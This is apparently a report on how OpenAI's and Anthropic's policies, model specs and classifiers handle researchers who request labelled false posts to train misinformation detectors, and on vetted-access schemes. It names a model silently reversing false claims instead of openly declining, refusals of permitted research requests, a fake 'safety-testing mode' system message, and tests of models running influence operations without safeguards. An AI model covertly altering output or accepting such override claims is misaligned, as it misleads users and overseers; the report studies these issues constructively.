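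Reversed claims would do more damage to a propagandist who published everything without reading it, since some of the posts would contradict his message. Musser thinks full automation may suit campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of individual posts matters little. Reversed claims would do little to stop such a campaign, because a post that contradicts the others can still distract people.

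A model can avoid misleading the researcher by reporting what it has left out. For the flu vaccine request, it could deliver 180 posts and add a separate note saying that it omitted 20 and listing the rumours they concerned. The researcher can then look for those examples elsewhere or record the gap.

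## Developers' rules and access for vetted researchers

A model may refuse a request that the developer's rules allow, or fulfil one that they prohibit. A usage policy governs what people may do with a model, while refusals come from the model's training or from a screening classifier. The policy, the training and the classifier can lead to different outcomes for the same set of labelled false texts, as the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic show.

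### What the policies forbid users to do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from creating or spreading false or misleading information about medical, health or science issues. A researcher who created a file of false vaccine posts would therefore break the rule even without publishing it. A similar clause covers misleading information about people, groups, events and laws. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

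Neither the disinformation section nor the elections section of Anthropic's policy has an exception for research. Elsewhere, the policy lets security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems that they own or have permission to test, and its surveillance rules allow for content moderation and journalism. The omission may be an oversight, since the policy's stated purpose is to prevent real-world harm and a labelled file on a researcher's computer deceives nobody, but a cautious university lawyer would probably follow the policy as written.

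Anthropic also forbids using its models' outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation. Read literally, this covers training a misinformation detector, even on true texts, because a detector is also an AI model. Anthropic probably had rival chatbots in mind, since its examples are "model scraping" and "model distillation", which mean using one model's outputs to build another. Using Claude's texts only to test a finished detector would not break this clause, though the rules on false content would still apply.

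OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, mostly restrict what people do with a text. Users may not deceive, defame or impersonate people, or interfere in elections, but no clause forbids writing something false. A labelled set of false posts about an invented clinic therefore seems to be allowed.

OpenAI's limit on training is also narrower than Anthropic's. Users may not train alternatives to OpenAI's models or services on its models' outputs, but they may otherwise use the models for research and benchmarking. A classifier that labels vaccine rumours is hardly an alternative to ChatGPT. A team that planned to sell its detector as a moderation service would have more reason to ask OpenAI first, because OpenAI offers developers its own moderation tools. The limit also covers using outputs to label or filter training data, so the same question arises for a team that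 uses an OpenAI model only as an LLM judge to clean its data.

OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", but the rule does not define the term, so it could cover a study of how often ChatGPT agrees to write disinformation. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, although Anthropic allows this with prior authorisation.

Developers' rules on elections can apply before anybody publishes anything. Anthropic forbids generating false information about candidates, parties or voting procedures. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits all users from creating fake testimonials, voter letters and comments. A research team that generated fake comments from voters to build a detector could therefore break OpenAI's rules.

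A US bill that OpenAI supports would restrict such a team less. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* says the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. A researcher who generated such content and kept it private would not be distributing it.

### What OpenAI wants its models to decline

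OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it. The rules below come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries mention no change to these rules.

Every rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Users, and companies that build on the model, can change many of the others. No root rule forbids false text as such. By default, the model should not mislead people, but a user can change that with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model should supply them because the user does not expect them to be true. A researcher who asks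 for false posts doesn't expect them to be true either, although the posts have to look more genuine than satire does.

One of OpenAI's root rules forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but it should decline to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for such content, so a research purpose makes no difference. The model may paraphrase, translate or classify such a post that the user supplies, as long as it adds no new forbidden material. A research team could therefore get variants of existing targeted propaganda but no new examples.

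In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI's reason for not relying on users' accounts of themselves is that anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

For less restricted content, a stated purpose can make a large difference. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a self-described shop owner which methods to look out for. If a thief uses that answer, OpenAI treats it as human misuse, to be handled under its usage policies. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should usually assume the best and never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Under this approach, a researcher who asks for an ordinary false rumour shouldn't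 have to present credentials.

GPT-5.4's refusals in the tests by Huang and colleagues are compatible with this approach, because those requests openly asked for misleading articles and gave the model less reason to assume good intentions. Silently reversing a claim instead of refusing would not be acceptable, because under the Model Spec a model that cannot carry out an instruction should be explicit about it.

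### How Anthropic trains and screens

Anthropic trains Claude partly by rewarding replies that reflect chosen values and traits. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the constitution that sets out Claude's values includes the principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. This principle is about fairness between opinions and does not address writing false statements for a dataset.

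Anthropic also tested two models on 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or all but about one. These scores are weak evidence of how the models treat researchers. Refusing to write labelled false posts counted as a success if that request was in the harmful half, and the test did not cover the problem if neither half included such a request.

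Besides training its models, Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for possible violations of its usage policy and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Some safeguards block outputs immediately, but Anthropic states in the policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Monitoring can also lead to a warning, restricted access or a closed account, so a research team could receive all the texts it requested and lose its account later. Users of OpenAI's services can appeal if they think the company has enforced its policy wrongly.

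### One request, three answers

Suppose a team asks for 100 posts about a measles vaccine, half true and half false, each labeled. The team explains that it will use the posts to train a detector and will not publish them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy allow it? | No, on a literal reading | Probably, if the detector does not compete with OpenAI's products |
| Will the model write the posts? | It may comply or refuse | The Model Spec gives it no clear reason to refuse, but it may do so anyway |
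| Will a classifier block them? | Possibly, because half the posts are health misinformation | Possibly, for the same reason |

Claude might write all 100 posts even if the team's request broke the policy, while ChatGPT might write none even if the team had permission. A small change to the request can also change the outcome. For example, OpenAI's model should refuse to write false posts designed to turn young voters against the health minister, whatever the team plans to use them for.

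### Existing schemes for approved users

Anthropic and OpenAI already relax some restrictions for people they have vetted. Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in August 2026 the company began offering two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to approved people who defend computer systems. Blue gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding security weaknesses.

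None of these schemes is for misinformation research, and neither company's usage policy mentions one that is. The closest is a general provision that lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from some of its rules. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what they want to do, which safeguards are in place and what they promise. A misinformation research team could ask for an exemption, but the example OpenAI gives is national security and law enforcement.

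### How vetted access could work

A developer vetting misinformation researchers for access would have to check more than a university email address. It could confirm the applicant's identity, then contact the institution at an address it had found independently. These checks would not expose a sham institute with sincere employees, such as the one behind the Russian operation in Latin America, so the developer would also have to check who ran and funded the organisation.

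Applicants would submit a protocol stating the number, topics and languages of the texts, who could see them, and what the team would publish. An ethics board could approve the protocol, but the developer would also need its own reviewer to consider the risk to people outside the study.

The developer could check the logs against the protocol. If a team approved to study measles rumours in Urdu began requesting articles about a named election candidate, the developer could suspend its access and ask why. The limit on the number of texts should also depend on the protocol. Choi and colleagues wanted up to 20,000 tweets from each model, while Huang and colleagues made 120 direct requests to each. A fixed limit of 1,000 texts would be enough for Huang's benchmark but would make Choi's training experiment impossible.

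For an approved team, the developer would have to change the policy, the screening and the model's behaviour together. The model could still refuse if the developer only switched off a classifier. Changing only the model could still leave the team without permission to train a detector on the text it generates.

OpenAI could use a system message, an instruction that only the company can supply, to change some of its models' behaviour for approved accounts. It could not use one to allow targeted political propaganda, because a root rule prohibits it and system messages cannot override root rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a special safety-testing mode, and the model is still expected to refuse a prohibited request. To allow such propaganda, OpenAI would have to change the rule or provide a different model.

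OpenAI describes less restricted models as "very useful for safety testing and red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but says its public models should follow the Model Spec. Anthropic has tested its models with and without safeguards to see whether they could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

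That result is a good reason not to give researchers a model with every safeguard removed. A team that needs false measles posts has no use for help running a network of fake accounts. The developer could also generate the approved texts itself and send them to the team, so that nobody outside the company used the less restricted model. But the team could not easily adjust its requests after seeing the results, and the company would control the evidence in studies of its own product.

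### The proposal for adjustable safeguards

Choi and colleagues call for language models with adjustable safeguards so that researchers can generate misinformation under controlled conditions. They argue that heavy moderation can make the generated texts less diverse and less representative. They do not provide a design for the system, leaving open who would control the safeguards and how to vet users.

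Their experiment gives only modest support for the idea. GPT-4o refused so few requests that including the missing tweets would probably have made little difference to the classifier, unless those tweets covered subjects that the others missed. Adjusted safeguards might help more by reducing reversed claims.

A developer could test the proposal before building an access scheme by sending the same requests to two versions of a model, one with its usual safeguards and one with the safeguards on false text relaxed. Researchers would then train the same classifier on each set of texts and test both classifiers on real posts. They should also check a sample of the texts by hand to find out whether any improvement came from fewer refusals, fewer reversed claims or a different style. If the two classifiers performed equally well, the developer would have little reason to build the scheme for training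 detectors.

### Costs, and the gain over open-weight models

Researchers with vetted access would lose some privacy. Logs would link their names to a large collection of false text and reveal unpublished work to the company. The logs could endanger someone who studies the propaganda of the government they live under. Identity checks can require sensitive data too. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that from July 2026 Anthropic could ask individual subscribers for government identification and biometric data, but that the company has not explained exactly when it would.

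Institutional checks would favour people at large universities. An independent researcher may have no ethics board, and a small institution in a poorer country may have nobody to handle the paperwork. The researchers excluded could be the ones who know the rumours best, like the regional team members who chose the claims for Khan and colleagues' dataset. To include more of them, a scheme could accept a reference from an established researcher or fact-checking organisation in place of a university post, and could pay for an outside ethics review. A government can also exclude researchers whom a company would accept. Techzine reports that in June 2026 the United States blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models within days of their release.

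Leaks are easier to contain with vetted access than with a downloadable model. If an approved user shared a password or sold the generated texts, the developer could close the account, but texts already released would remain in circulation.

Reviewing applications would cost a large company little. If each took four hours of staff time at $60 an hour, 500 would cost $120,000. It would be a heavier burden for a university group, as Zellers found when his team vetted applicants for Grover. Applicants would also lose time, which matters most when they need examples of rumours about a new epidemic.

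For training an ordinary detector, a commercial model seems to offer too little gain over an open-weight one to justify seeking vetted access. In the COVID-19 experiment, the classifier scored nearly as high with tweets from Llama 3.1 8B as with tweets from GPT-4o. Vetted access would be more useful to a team that needed text in a language that open-weight models write badly, or that wanted to know whether detectors recognise false text from a particular commercial model.

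A written exception to the rules would cost less than a vetting scheme and help more people. Anthropic could exempt labelled false text that researchers keep private and use to build or test detectors, much as it already exempts authorised security research. It could also give general permission to train detectors on that text. OpenAI could define "unsolicited safety testing" so that researchers know whether they are allowed to count refusals. These changes would not make a model write anything it now declines to write, but researchers could use the text they can already get without wondering whether they had broken the rules.
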